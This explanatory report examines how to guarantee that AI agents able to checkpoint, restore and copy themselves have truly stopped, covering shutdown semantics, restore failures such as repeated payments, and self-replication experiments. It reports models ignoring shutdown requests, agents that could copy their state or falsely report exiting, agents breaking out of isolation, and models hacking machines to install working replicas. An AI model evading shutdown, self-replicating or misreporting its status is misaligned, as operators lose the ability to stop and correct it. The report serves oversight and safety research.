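# Shutdown guarantees for AI agents that can save, restore and copy their own state

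## What it means to guarantee that an agent has stopped

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program sends text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's replies (such as running a command or calling another company's service), feeds back the results, and repeats until the work is finished or someone interrupts it. Such jobs can take hours or days, so the programs save their progress. Anyone who can reload this saved progress can also do so on a different machine, or on several at once. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) says that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can schedule tasks for itself, work unattended in the cloud, and split one run among up to a thousand copies of itself.

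Stopping an ordinary program means ending its process, and the operating system can confirm that the process has ended. That confirmation is much weaker evidence that an agent has stopped if the agent has saved state and helpers elsewhere. The law barely addresses this problem. The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure for high-risk systems, but the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate an interruption. When an agent is spread across several places, it is not obvious what a stop button should act on.

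A *stop order* is the recorded decision that an agent and everything derived from it must stop. A guarantee is a statement of what will be true after the stop order, together with the conditions under which the statement holds.

### The parts of an agent

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the program that feeds the model text, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. *Agent state* is everything needed to continue a particular agent's work, which includes more than the model and harness.

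| Part | Contents | Typical size | Does the agent need it to continue elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | 2 GB to 1.6 TB | Yes, or access to a service that runs them |
| Harness | The loop, the tools, the permission checks | 100 to about a million lines of code | Yes, though another harness may do |
| Conversation | Instructions, replies and tool results so far | Up to a few megabytes of text | Yes |
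| Memory | Notes and search indexes kept between sessions | Kilobytes to tens of megabytes | Usually |
| Files | The workspace and installed software | Depends on the task | Those that the task uses |
| Credentials | Keys and tokens for other systems | Kilobytes | To act, but not to run |
| Pending jobs | Scheduled tasks, queued requests, delegated work | Kilobytes, mostly in other systems | No, and they can go ahead without it |

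Nearly all of an agent's bulk is in its model's weights. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models released six models whose weights range from 2.2 GB to 758 GB (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B at 51.8 GiB, or 28.8 GiB in a more compact number format, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives 1.56 TB for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The size of the weights seldom stops an agent from moving elsewhere, even though Kimi K3's would take about 35 hours to transfer over a 100-megabit connection. Anyone can download Kimi K3 at the destination, and an agent built on a closed model never holds the weights, because it reaches them through an access key a few dozen characters long.

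The state that distinguishes an agent from a newly started one is small. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists a context window, the most text the model can take in at once, of one million tokens, or roughly 4 MB of English. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the stored transcript as an append-only log from which a harness can rebuild everything else it needs. The agent system in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) writes its complete state to one directory at the end of every session, with an ordered record of events and a snapshot for resuming. The harness can also be replaced. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, includes an importer for Claude Code's sessions and settings.

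A running agent uses far more memory than this, but it can leave most of it behind. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, distinguish state that a session can lose from state that it must keep. A session can lose its KV cache, the intermediate results that save the model from rereading the whole conversation at each step, because the serving software can recompute it from the conversation. The cache reached 11 GB for a single Claude Code session, and *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) reports sessions whose cache approaches the memory of an entire GPU. A session can also lose most of the working memory of its sandbox, the walled-off environment where the agent's commands run. Chang and colleagues measured a median peak of 0.8 GB for this memory and a maximum of 28 GB during compilation and testing. The state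 a session must keep includes changed files, installed software and, for research agents, a search index with a median size of 7.4 MB. For many agents, this state would fit in 50 MB, which an ordinary connection can transfer in about four seconds.

Credentials and pending jobs behave differently from the rest. An agent restored without credentials can still reason, but it cannot use protected systems until somebody issues new ones. A pending job sits in another company's scheduler or queue and no longer depends on the agent. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary in the same place. Its model of agent recovery includes an "outside world" of payment systems, mailboxes and remote services that does not change when somebody rolls the agent back.

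### A running example

The following case is small enough to hold in the head and contains most of the difficulties.

- Agent A has started agent B at a second provider and agent C on a customer's server. B has started agent D.
- Credentials last 15 minutes, after which an agent must obtain new ones.
- Every 10 minutes the operator's platform writes a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of agent state from which work can resume, to storage in two regions.
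- One scheduled job is due at 03:00, and one payment is already waiting in a payment service's queue.
- At 02:00 the operator gives the stop order. At that moment a network failure cuts C off, and the link stays down for two hours.

Suppose that by 02:01 A's process has exited and B's provider has acknowledged a request to cancel. The operator's dashboard might well show a green tick.

### Four claims that "it has stopped" can make

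The most important claim for outsiders is that there will be *no further effects*. An effect is an action that changes something outside the agent, such as making a payment, sending a message or writing a file. *Quiescence* is the condition in which nothing that depends on the stopped agent's authority can still cause an effect. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, define it precisely and deliberately narrowly. Under their definition, work that someone else has independently authorised may continue, and effects that a provider accepted before it stopped taking the agent's requests still stand. In the example, the claim of no further effects is false at 02:01. It would still be false if all four agents had exited, because the payment and the 03:00 job can proceed without them.

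Monitoring tools usually support the claim *no running process*. Zhu and Wang construct a case in which a controller receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the agent's token and observes the local process exit, while a message that a queue accepted earlier still lets a remote worker turn a reservation into a real transaction. All three observations are correct, but the work has not stopped. Even such observations can be hard to get. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) measured the stop controls of several agent frameworks and found that cancellations and timeouts can leave work running. According to the paper, this gap stays hidden in everyday use because current models mostly make their consequential calls one at a time. Joshi applied a checklist to his own harness, which failed the item on whether a stop holds everywhere. An agent's exit can also start new work. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI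 Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that launches a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, so the task has to be disabled before anyone stops the agent.

The implication also fails in the other direction. If all of D's outputs were blocked, its process could run all day without having any effects.

*No possibility of restore* means that nobody can start the agent again from a checkpoint. In the example, two regions each hold a checkpoint at most ten minutes old. An agent restored from either one would resume from its state before 02:00, without the stop order in its conversation. Even if the agent had agreed to stop at 02:00, the restored copy would have no record of agreeing.

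*No copy anywhere* is a stronger claim, because a copy can exist without being usable. If the operator encrypted the checkpoints and then destroyed the only key, nobody can restore them, but the copies are still on the disks. The claim cannot be guaranteed for the weights of a public model, and nobody needs it to be. It makes sense only for the parts specific to this agent, which may have spread into backups, the model provider's logs and the customer's server. It does not include the claim about effects, because the queued payment contains no part of the agent and can still go through after every copy is deleted.

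In the first hour, an operator mostly needs the claim about effects, because the agent can harm other people only through its effects. The remaining claims matter later, because a process that is still running, or a checkpoint that someone can still load, may produce effects as soon as it gets new credentials.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of claims about running systems. A *safety* property states that nothing bad ever happens, and a *liveness* property states that something good eventually happens. Formally, an execution is an infinite sequence of states, and a property is the set of executions that satisfy it. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it does so at some finite point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) describes a liveness property as one that no finite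 beginning of an execution can refute, because some continuation would still satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any definition of "stopped" combines a condition that must never be violated with one that must eventually be met. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) extends their theorem from yes-or-no properties to measured ones.

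"No further effects after the stop" is a safety property, so a single payment at 03:10 violates it permanently. A system can satisfy it by doing nothing, so a payment service that refuses every request from these agents keeps the claim true on its side whether or not the agents have exited. "After" is hard to define because providers do not act at the same instant, and a request already in flight may arrive at 02:00:01. Zhu and Wang therefore count from the moment each provider puts up its own barrier, and they require an exact account of whatever each one accepted before that.

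"Every process exits" is a liveness property, so no observation can contradict it. At 02:30 C has not exited as far as anyone knows, but it may still do so, and the same will be true at 04:30 and next week. Such a promise is of little use to an operator, which is why a stop needs a deadline. "Every process has exited by 02:15" is a safety property, and at 02:15 it is either true or broken. A promise with a deadline can fail, and keeping it requires some assumption about how quickly messages arrive or clocks run. "None of these processes starts again afterwards" is another safety property.

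The claims about restoring and copying also combine liveness and safety. Liveness requires that someone delete the copies or destroy the keys, and safety requires that no usable copy appear after that. Violations of these claims can be harder to detect than a late payment, which leaves a record at a bank. A copy on a forgotten backup disk breaks the claim without any event that an observer would notice. A safety violation occurs at a finite point by definition, but it may go unseen. Claims about what is possible are even harder to check, because a history in which nobody loads the checkpoint looks exactly like one in which nobody could have loaded it. To test such a claim, an operator has to find out which of the parts needed to restore the agent survive and who could combine them, because observing events is not enough.

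### Faults that a stop must survive

A stop that works on a quiet afternoon with every machine healthy is the easy case. Four kinds of fault make it harder.

When a machine *crashes*, an agent running on it may not stay stopped, because many platforms automatically restart crashed jobs from the latest checkpoint. The machine that sends the stop order can also crash after reaching A and B but before reaching D. It therefore has to write the order to durable storage before it sends the first message, so that a replacement can finish sending it.

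A sender who gets no reply to an order cannot tell whether the order or the reply was lost, and the only remedy is to send the order again. Receiving the order twice must therefore have the same effect as receiving it once.

A *partition* is a network failure that leaves some machines unable to reach others. During the two-hour partition, C may have crashed, finished or kept working at full speed. The operator cannot tell which, and no message can make C exit. The claim about effects is easier to support, because some of the services that C would act on are on the reachable side and can refuse its requests. The customer's own server is on C's side of the break, so the operator cannot make it do the same. Zhu and Wang's protocol has three possible results, *quiescent*, *not quiescent* and *indeterminate*, and neither a timeout nor a partition can change *indeterminate* to *quiescent*.

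Finally, a *participant can lie*. Distributed-systems engineers call this a Byzantine fault, a term that also covers honest malfunction. Examples include a storage provider that confirms a deletion but keeps a backup, a hacked server, and an agent that falsely reports that its helpers have exited. Zhu and Wang's proofs hold only under *complete mediation*, the condition that every effect passes through a check the agent cannot avoid or alter. A provider that offers no trustworthy way to query, block or time out its pending work cannot contribute to a proof that the agent has stopped.

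### Agents that obey, ignore or resist

How much these faults matter depends on how the agent behaves. An agent that obeys can help with the shutdown, since it may know which helpers it started and which jobs it scheduled. An agent that ignores a stop request keeps running, as does a script it launched earlier that cannot read the request. An agent that resists may use its abilities to keep running, for instance by copying its state elsewhere or falsely reporting that it has exited.

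Current models show the first two behaviours and a mild form of the third. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded agent sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven models, giving each model a way to check the operator's signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of terminal tasks and 1.4% on sessions from real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on the terminal tasks. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In earlier runs without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the terminal tasks was 47.5% and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 was 23.0%, and in 77% of all the failures the model continued the task without objecting. The opposite risk is that an agent obeys a forged order. Gemini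 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases when the researchers planted an unsigned stop request in files it was reading.

These tests record a model's immediate response to a request, and no commands ran on the two benchmarks, so they do not measure determined resistance. Agents have already shown the abilities such resistance would take. Perez recounts how, in July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test, meant to be isolated from one another, set up a message board and broke out to the open internet, where 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. They were not evading a stop order, but an agent that wanted to evade one would need much the same skills.

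Small failure rates also add up across copies. If each of a thousand copies independently ignored one shutdown request in a thousand, the chance that all of them would stop would be about 37%. Copies of the same agent are unlikely to fail independently, which could make the outcome better or much worse.

A separate line of research tries to make agents willing to be stopped. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong sought an agent that shuts down when its operators press a button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the pressing, and passes the same behaviour on to any systems it creates. They found no design that met all their conditions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong showed that some methods of learning from reward, including Q-learning, do not teach an agent to avoid interruptions, while others must be modified to prevent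 this. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), Thornley proved that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when this requires a sacrifice, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. Success in this research would make every stop easier, especially if agents passed the behaviour on to systems they created, which in the example would cover B, C and D. It would still leave some cases uncovered, because the queued payment is not an agent that can be made willing to stop, C cannot obey an order that has not arrived, and a copy restored from the 01:50 checkpoint has never received one. A guarantee that covers those cases has to rest on the machines and services around the agent, and on the people who run them.

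## How agents save and restore their state

Agents save checkpoints so that they lose only a few minutes of work after an interruption such as a crash or a lost connection. A stop order is also an interruption, and software built to undo interruptions will undo a stop order too unless someone has arranged otherwise. The methods for saving and restoring state come from research on distributed systems and are much older than language models. Difficulties arise as soon as someone wants to save two programs that exchange messages.

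### Snapshots of a system that keeps moving

Suppose an operator wants one checkpoint of agents A and B, which run on different machines and exchange messages. The machines share no clock, so they cannot save at the same instant, and a record that combines different instants can show an impossible state. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, give the example of two processes, p and q, that pass a single token back and forth. If p is recorded while it holds the token, and the connection is recorded just after p sends it, the combined record contains two tokens. If the connection is recorded before p sends the token, and p is recorded afterwards, the record can contain none. If the token were permission to make one payment, restoring the first record would allow two payments, and restoring the second would lose the permission.

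The algorithm assumes that connections lose nothing and deliver messages in the order sent. It adds one message, the *marker*, which has no effect on the work. After a process records its own state, it must send a marker on each outgoing connection before it sends anything else there. If a process receives a marker before it has recorded its state, it records its state at once and records the connection that delivered the marker as empty. If it has already recorded its state, it records that connection as holding the messages that arrived on it after the process recorded its state and before the marker arrived.

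With a message in transit, the algorithm runs like this:

1. p records its state and sends a marker to q.
2. p sends message M to q, behind the marker.
3. The marker is slow. Meanwhile q sends message M′ to p, and p receives it.
4. The marker reaches q. q records its own state, in which it has sent M′ and not yet received M. It records the connection from p as empty and sends a marker back.
5. That marker reaches p. Since M′ arrived after p had recorded its state, p records the connection from q as containing M′.

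The assembled snapshot shows p before it sent M, q after it sent M′, and M′ still on its way. The system was never in that state, because p had already sent M when q sent M′. The snapshot is still usable because neither send depended on the other. They could have happened in the opposite order, and the system would then have passed through the recorded state. Chandy and Lamport prove the general case by swapping independent events until every event the snapshot includes comes before every event it leaves out. The system can therefore always go from the state in which recording began to the recorded state, and from there to the state in which recording ended.

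A *cut* consists of each process's history up to some point. According to Papers We Love's *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems*, a cut is *consistent* when it is closed under causal precedence, meaning that if it includes an event, it also includes every event that led to it. A consistent cut that includes the receipt of a message must therefore include its sending, but it can include a message that has been sent and not yet received.

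Chandy and Lamport wanted snapshots mainly to detect *stable* properties, which stay true once they become true. Their first example is that a computation has terminated. They add that such a property is not strictly stable if something breaks the deadlock and restarts the computation, and they set that case aside. That case is central for agents with checkpoints. If an operator correctly establishes at 02:15 that all four agents have terminated, restoring one at 02:16 makes that false.

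### Rolling back after a crash

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes how to use saved states, or checkpoints, to recover from a failure. In the simplest scheme, called *uncoordinated*, each process saves checkpoints on its own schedule. This can force other processes to go back when one fails. Suppose process D crashes and returns to a checkpoint from before it sent process B a result. B now holds a message that D, in its restored state, has not sent, so B must also go back to a point before the message arrived. If B had since sent a message to process A, A must go back too. In the worst case, this *domino effect* returns every process to its starting point, however many checkpoints it had saved.

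*Coordinated* checkpoints avoid the domino effect. In the basic version, a coordinator sends every process a request to save, and each one pauses, clears its connections, writes a tentative checkpoint and replies. Once all have replied, the coordinator sends a second message to make the new checkpoints permanent and discard the old ones. The Chandy–Lamport algorithm achieves the same consistency without the pause. Coordination can also reduce the number of saved copies someone may later have to find. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, coordinated processes need one permanent checkpoint each, while N uncoordinated processes may have to keep up to N(N+1)/2 in total, even with the best possible pruning. For the four agents in the example, that is up to ten checkpoints instead of four.

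The other main method in the survey is to keep a *message log*. The system records every unpredictable event since the last checkpoint, such as an incoming message, and replays these events in order after a crash. This works only if the process behaves deterministically between recorded events. Language models generally do not, even on settings meant to remove randomness, because rounding in the graphics processors varies from run to run. An agent's log therefore has to include the model's replies.

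Elnozahy and colleagues describe the common practice of saving each outside input to a log before the program processes it. If the operator sends the agent a stop order as a message, the order enters the log, and a faithful replay delivers it again. If the operator kills the process instead, the log has no record of the stop, so recovery software cannot distinguish it from a crash.

The outside world cannot be rolled back, so before the system releases any output, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sent that output. This requirement is called the *output commit problem*. The protocols also generally assume a network without partitions, so they do not cover agent C's situation at 02:00.

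### What agent software saves, and for how long

Wu and colleagues examined twelve agent systems and found three kinds of checkpoint. *Framework-state* checkpoints save the conversation, progress through the workflow, finished results and pending steps, but not the files. *Workspace* checkpoints save project files, usually in a hidden version-control repository, but not running programs or installed software. *Whole-machine* checkpoints save the sandbox's disk, memory and running programs, and take up the most storage.

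The table covers the five systems studied closely. LangGraph and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents, Hermes is a general-purpose agent, Cline is a coding agent that runs inside a programmer's editor, and E2B rents out sandboxes.

| System | What it saves | When | Kept by default | Can one checkpoint start several agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (framework) | Messages, intermediate results, steps still to run | After each step, once the developer has attached a store | Without limit | Yes, by branching from any checkpoint |
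| CrewAI (framework) | Inputs, task progress and outputs, agents' memory | After each finished task, once enabled | Without limit | Yes, by forking |
| Hermes (workspace) | Project files of up to 10 MB each | Before file changes and recognised destructive commands, once enabled | At most 20 per project and 500 MB in all | Not directly; a rollback restores files in place |
| Cline (workspace) | All workspace files, each set linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands, without anyone enabling it | Without limit | Not directly; a rollback restores files, history or both in place |
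| E2B (whole machine) | Disk, memory and running programs | When the application asks | Until someone deletes it | Yes, any number |

Four of the five keep checkpoints indefinitely, and the checkpoints accumulate fast. LangChain's *Checkpointers*, the documentation for LangGraph, shows a two-step workflow that leaves four checkpoints. LangChain lists unlimited growth as a common problem and advises developers to delete old checkpoints or set an expiry. LangGraph can resume from any checkpoint, so an operator who wants to rule out a restore has to deal with all of them.

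A restored agent may also differ from the one that stopped. CrewAI lets users edit a checkpoint's inputs and the results of finished tasks before they resume or fork it. If CrewAI fails to write a checkpoint, it logs the error and continues the run, so the newest checkpoint may be older than the schedule suggests. The same can happen in Hawk, the evaluation platform of the research group METR, because Hawk saves only between an agent's turns. If Hawk is set to save every ten minutes, it still saves nothing during a forty-minute turn. Hawk also has a manual setting that lets the agent decide when to save.

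Some products create a checkpoint when the agent is stopped. The hosting company Vercel's ordinary stop command for a sandbox saves a snapshot of its disk before shutting it down, unless the customer has chosen a non-persistent sandbox. Deleting the sandbox leaves its snapshots in place by default, and Vercel keeps each for 30 days after its last use. LangGraph has a mode that saves only when a run exits, including when it exits with an error, so in that mode a sudden kill leaves less saved state than an orderly shutdown.

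Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), deletes checkpoints by default when an evaluation completes successfully. If someone halts the evaluation partway through, this default does not remove its checkpoints.

### A stop at 12:07 and a restore from 12:00

This example of a restore involves a smaller stop than the one at 02:00. On an ordinary day, the operator wants to stop only agent A, and the platform has a recovery service that restarts any agent whose process has disappeared.

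- At 11:58 A obtains a credential, valid until 12:13.
- At 12:00 the platform writes a checkpoint. A's conversation at this point includes a manager's approval for one payment to a supplier.
- At 12:04 A makes the payment.
- At 12:05 A asks B to update the accounts.
- At 12:07 the operator gives the stop order and kills A's process.
- At 12:08 the recovery service finds A missing and restores it from the 12:00 checkpoint.

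The restored agent's conversation ends at 12:00, before the stop order. It shows the approval as unused and the payment as still to be made. If the checkpoint includes the credential, the agent can use it for another five minutes and then request a new one from an issuer that may have no record of the stop order. The agent's most likely next action is to pay the supplier again.

B has received a request that the restored A has not yet sent, so the two agents' states no longer form a consistent cut. A recovery service that used the standard method would fix this by rolling B back too, and the operator's attempt to stop one agent would end with both restarted.

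No component malfunctioned here. The checkpoint was accurate and the recovery service worked as designed, but the only record of the stop was somewhere the service didn't check.

### Old approvals and repeated payments

A bank may not catch the second payment. Many services ask callers to attach a unique reference to each request so that they can recognise and ignore retries. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this protection assumes a retry is identical to the original. An ordinary program sends the same request again, but a restored agent writes the request afresh, often with a new reference, in which case the bank treats it as a new payment.

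The paper's test of this used Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that checked for duplicate references. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate transaction. None of the ten runs without a checkpoint did, so the fault lies in the restore, not in a general tendency of the model to pay twice. Ten runs on one model cannot give a rate for agents in general. But the mechanism does not depend on anything peculiar to that model, and a survey of twelve agent frameworks in the same paper found none that guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

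Approvals come back in the same way. A single-use approval that the agent used after the checkpoint appears unused in the restored conversation. Whether it still works depends on the service that receives it. The simulated service accepted the reused approval in both trials when it checked only that the approval was genuine, but refused it every time when it kept its own list of used approvals. The test was very small, but a larger one is hardly needed, because a restore rewinds the agent's memory without changing the service's records. Only those records can then show that the approval was used. In the example, the 12:00 approval is harmless if the payment service has a record of what happened at 12:04.

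Zheng and colleagues propose a repair in which a program between the agent and its tools logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. It ignores details that naturally vary, such as timestamps, and checks those that show the intent, such as the amount and recipient. If the request matches an earlier one, the program returns the earlier answer instead of repeating the action. If it differs in substance, the program blocks it until someone explicitly declares a new branch of the work. If it relies on an approval that has already been used, the program warns the agent before it makes the attempt. The researchers have not yet built the system, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a request or be misled by a deceptive one. The repair would probably prevent the second payment to the supplier, but it would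 not stop A, since a restored agent may do plenty of work that repeats no earlier action.

### Five ways for a restore to fail

Wu and colleagues tested restores on a larger scale. They ran 347 tasks on each of the five systems in the table, 1,735 runs in all, using DeepSeek-v4 as the model. In each run they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for five types of failure.

| Failure | What happens | Share of runs |
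|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | The checkpoint leaves out something that the agent needs, so the agent continues with a newer or older version | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | Restored parts come from different moments, such as a passed test and the files from before the fix | 28.2% |
| Changed outside world | A saved assumption no longer holds, such as a list of recipients that includes someone who has left | 11.4% |
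| Different replay | Repeated steps turn out differently from the first time | 67.7% |
| Forgotten effect | An action after the checkpoint stands, and the restored agent has no record of it | 2.3% |

The researchers used a broad test, counting a difference as relevant if it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, so the high figures do not mean that two in three restores cause harm. The low figure for forgotten effects is also misleading, because few of the tasks acted on outside services. In a separate experiment on 96 workflows that did, such as payments and messages, the researchers caused a failure between the action and the saving of its record. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the software acted before saving. It went wrong in 93 when the software saved before acting, often because the agent skipped an action that had never taken place. An operator who wants to know what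 A did before 12:07 should therefore ask the bank, since A's checkpoint may omit an action that happened or record one that did not.

Some failures depend on how the checkpoint is designed. E2B's whole-machine snapshots produced no missing internal state and no inconsistent checkpoints. All 489 inconsistent checkpoints came from Hermes and Cline, which can restore files and conversation to different moments. But a more complete snapshot does not help with a stop order, which is a change in the outside world. The state saved at 12:00 includes the assumption that A may run, which becomes false at 12:07. Outside conditions seldom changed between checkpoint and restore in the tests, but they have always changed when an agent is restored to a checkpoint from before a stop order. A perfect copy of A's machine will then resume the forbidden work more smoothly than a partial copy.

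### A contract for resuming

Developers who want to prevent these failures first need to know what their framework promises. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, proposes a contract with six properties that software can test:

- Recovery continues from the last recorded state.
- No effect happens twice on the same branch of the work.
- Different answers given at the same checkpoint lead to different branches.
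- The software never saves state that breaks its own declared format.
- One approval serves at most one resume, and a repeated delivery of it has no effect.
- The same saved record always leads to the same recovery decision.

A resume request must also show whether it is a retry or a deliberate fork. Khan proves that if the two look identical on arrival, no software can both honour every fork and ignore every repeated delivery.

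Khan then tested five frameworks, and each behaved differently. According to CrewAI's documentation, it resumes "without re-running completed work", yet a finished step ran again after a crash. CrewAI's own state looked correct afterwards, and Khan could detect the repetition only from a separate record of effects. LangGraph also repeated finished work when Khan killed its process, but not when the run had only paused for an approval. In another LangGraph test, Khan answered an approval request with yes, returned to the same checkpoint and answered no, but LangGraph continued with the earlier yes. This happened in all 80 runs with live Claude models making the tool calls, so a person who goes back to withdraw an approval may not succeed.

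The most serious failure occurs when several processes resume from one saved approval at the same moment. In 400 runs with two to sixteen LangGraph processes, a step that should have taken effect 400 times took effect 2,628 times. With sixteen simultaneous processes, one approval produced sixteen effects in every run. Each process read the approval as unused before any other had marked it as used, and this remained possible for as long as the approved step took to run. Khan has built and tested an optional fix, not yet public, that makes each process claim the approval in the shared store before acting. In all ten runs, one process went ahead and the software refused the others, even when the processes ran on different machines.

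None of the six properties covers whether a resume should happen at all. A framework that met the contract in full would still resume A at 12:08. Khan also requires that runs eventually complete (a liveness requirement), because software that refused every resume would otherwise pass. The framework pydantic-graph comes close to refusing every resume, since it could not load its own saved file after a crash in the middle of a step. Khan rightly counts this as a defect, but for an agent under a stop order, refusing every resume is the correct behaviour. The operator could partly enforce the stop by recording it as the completion of the run, since the contract makes a repeated resume of a completed run harmless, but a deliberate fork from an earlier checkpoint would still go ahead.

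The recovery service must therefore check for a stop order in a durable record outside the checkpoint before it restores anything, and refuse to restore if it finds one. Timing can defeat this rule, as it defeated LangGraph's approvals. Suppose A had crashed at 12:06, and the service checked at 12:06:59, found no order and started a new copy at 12:07:05. It would have missed any order issued between those times. To prevent this, the service has to check for an order and register the new copy in the same record in one indivisible step. Then either the service finds the stop order or the operator finds the new copy. The rule binds only software that checks the record, so someone with a copy of the 12:00 checkpoint can still load it on their own machine. To guard against that, an operator needs to keep the agent's credentials from being restored with it, seal checkpoints so that outdated ones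 cannot be restored, or delete every copy.

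## How agents replicate, and how many copies a stop must reach

In the restores described so far, a person or a recovery service started the new copy, but an agent that can run commands may be able to start one itself. A *replica* is any running copy of an agent, whether it coordinates with other copies or acts alone. The number of replicas a stop must reach depends on how fast new ones appear and how much they rely on one another.

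### Agents that install themselves on other machines

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, ran the most direct test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put an agent on one machine and a flawed web application on another. They gave the agent a single prompt to break into the second machine and install a complete working copy there, including the weights, the software that runs them and the harness, and then did not intervene. A run succeeded if the new replica answered requests. The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

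| Model | What it copied | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
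| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |

The figures without refusals are the better measure of ability, because a model that refuses one wording of a task may accept another. On that measure, Anthropic's Opus models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Much of the late improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs and copied the weights in 32, but only 6 of its replicas worked. Opus 4.6 copied the weights in 35 runs, and 29 of its replicas worked.

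Replicas are much harder for an operator to deal with if they can make further replicas. To test whether they can, the researchers saved the machines that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had taken over and started new runs from them. The replicas succeeded against a second target in 9% of runs and against a third in 6%. If the three steps were independent and the agent had one attempt at each, it would complete the chain about once in a thousand tries, but an agent left alone can keep trying.

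In a separate run, the researchers gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The model installed itself on a machine in the United States, that replica installed itself on one in Finland, and the next did the same in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. Each replica passed on the original prompt along with the weights, so the next copy had the same task. The last replica was in working order when the researchers ended the experiment. One run is not enough to estimate a success rate. Across the experiments, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes.

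In the running example, the network failure cuts agent C off from 02:00 to 04:00. At that speed, if C had this ability, suitable machines within reach and no failed attempts, there could be between 4 and 16 replicas of it when the link came back.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

The targets were deliberately weak. Each had a single flaw that was easy to exploit, no defensive software, and stored login details that gave access to the whole machine. Real web applications rarely store such details. The prompt named the target, which had GPUs large enough for the model. Air and colleagues acknowledge all this and expect finding suitable machines to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence called the result a sequence of fairly standard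 intrusion tasks. Experts also told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious.

The objection about size is weaker than the objection about the targets. The most successful open-weight model in the test was also the smallest, and it runs on one GPU. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face's public site instead of copying them, so a limit on exporting weights would not have prevented replication in those runs.

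*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, on a more varied network. The researchers built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. They released it in an isolated network of 33 machines with flaws common in company networks. Over 15 runs of seven days each, the worm installed itself on an average of 20.4 machines, and the longest line of copies ran to seven generations. Because the researchers planted the flaws and wrote a harness specially for the job, the result is good evidence of what people could build but weak evidence of what an ordinary agent could do with its ordinary tools.

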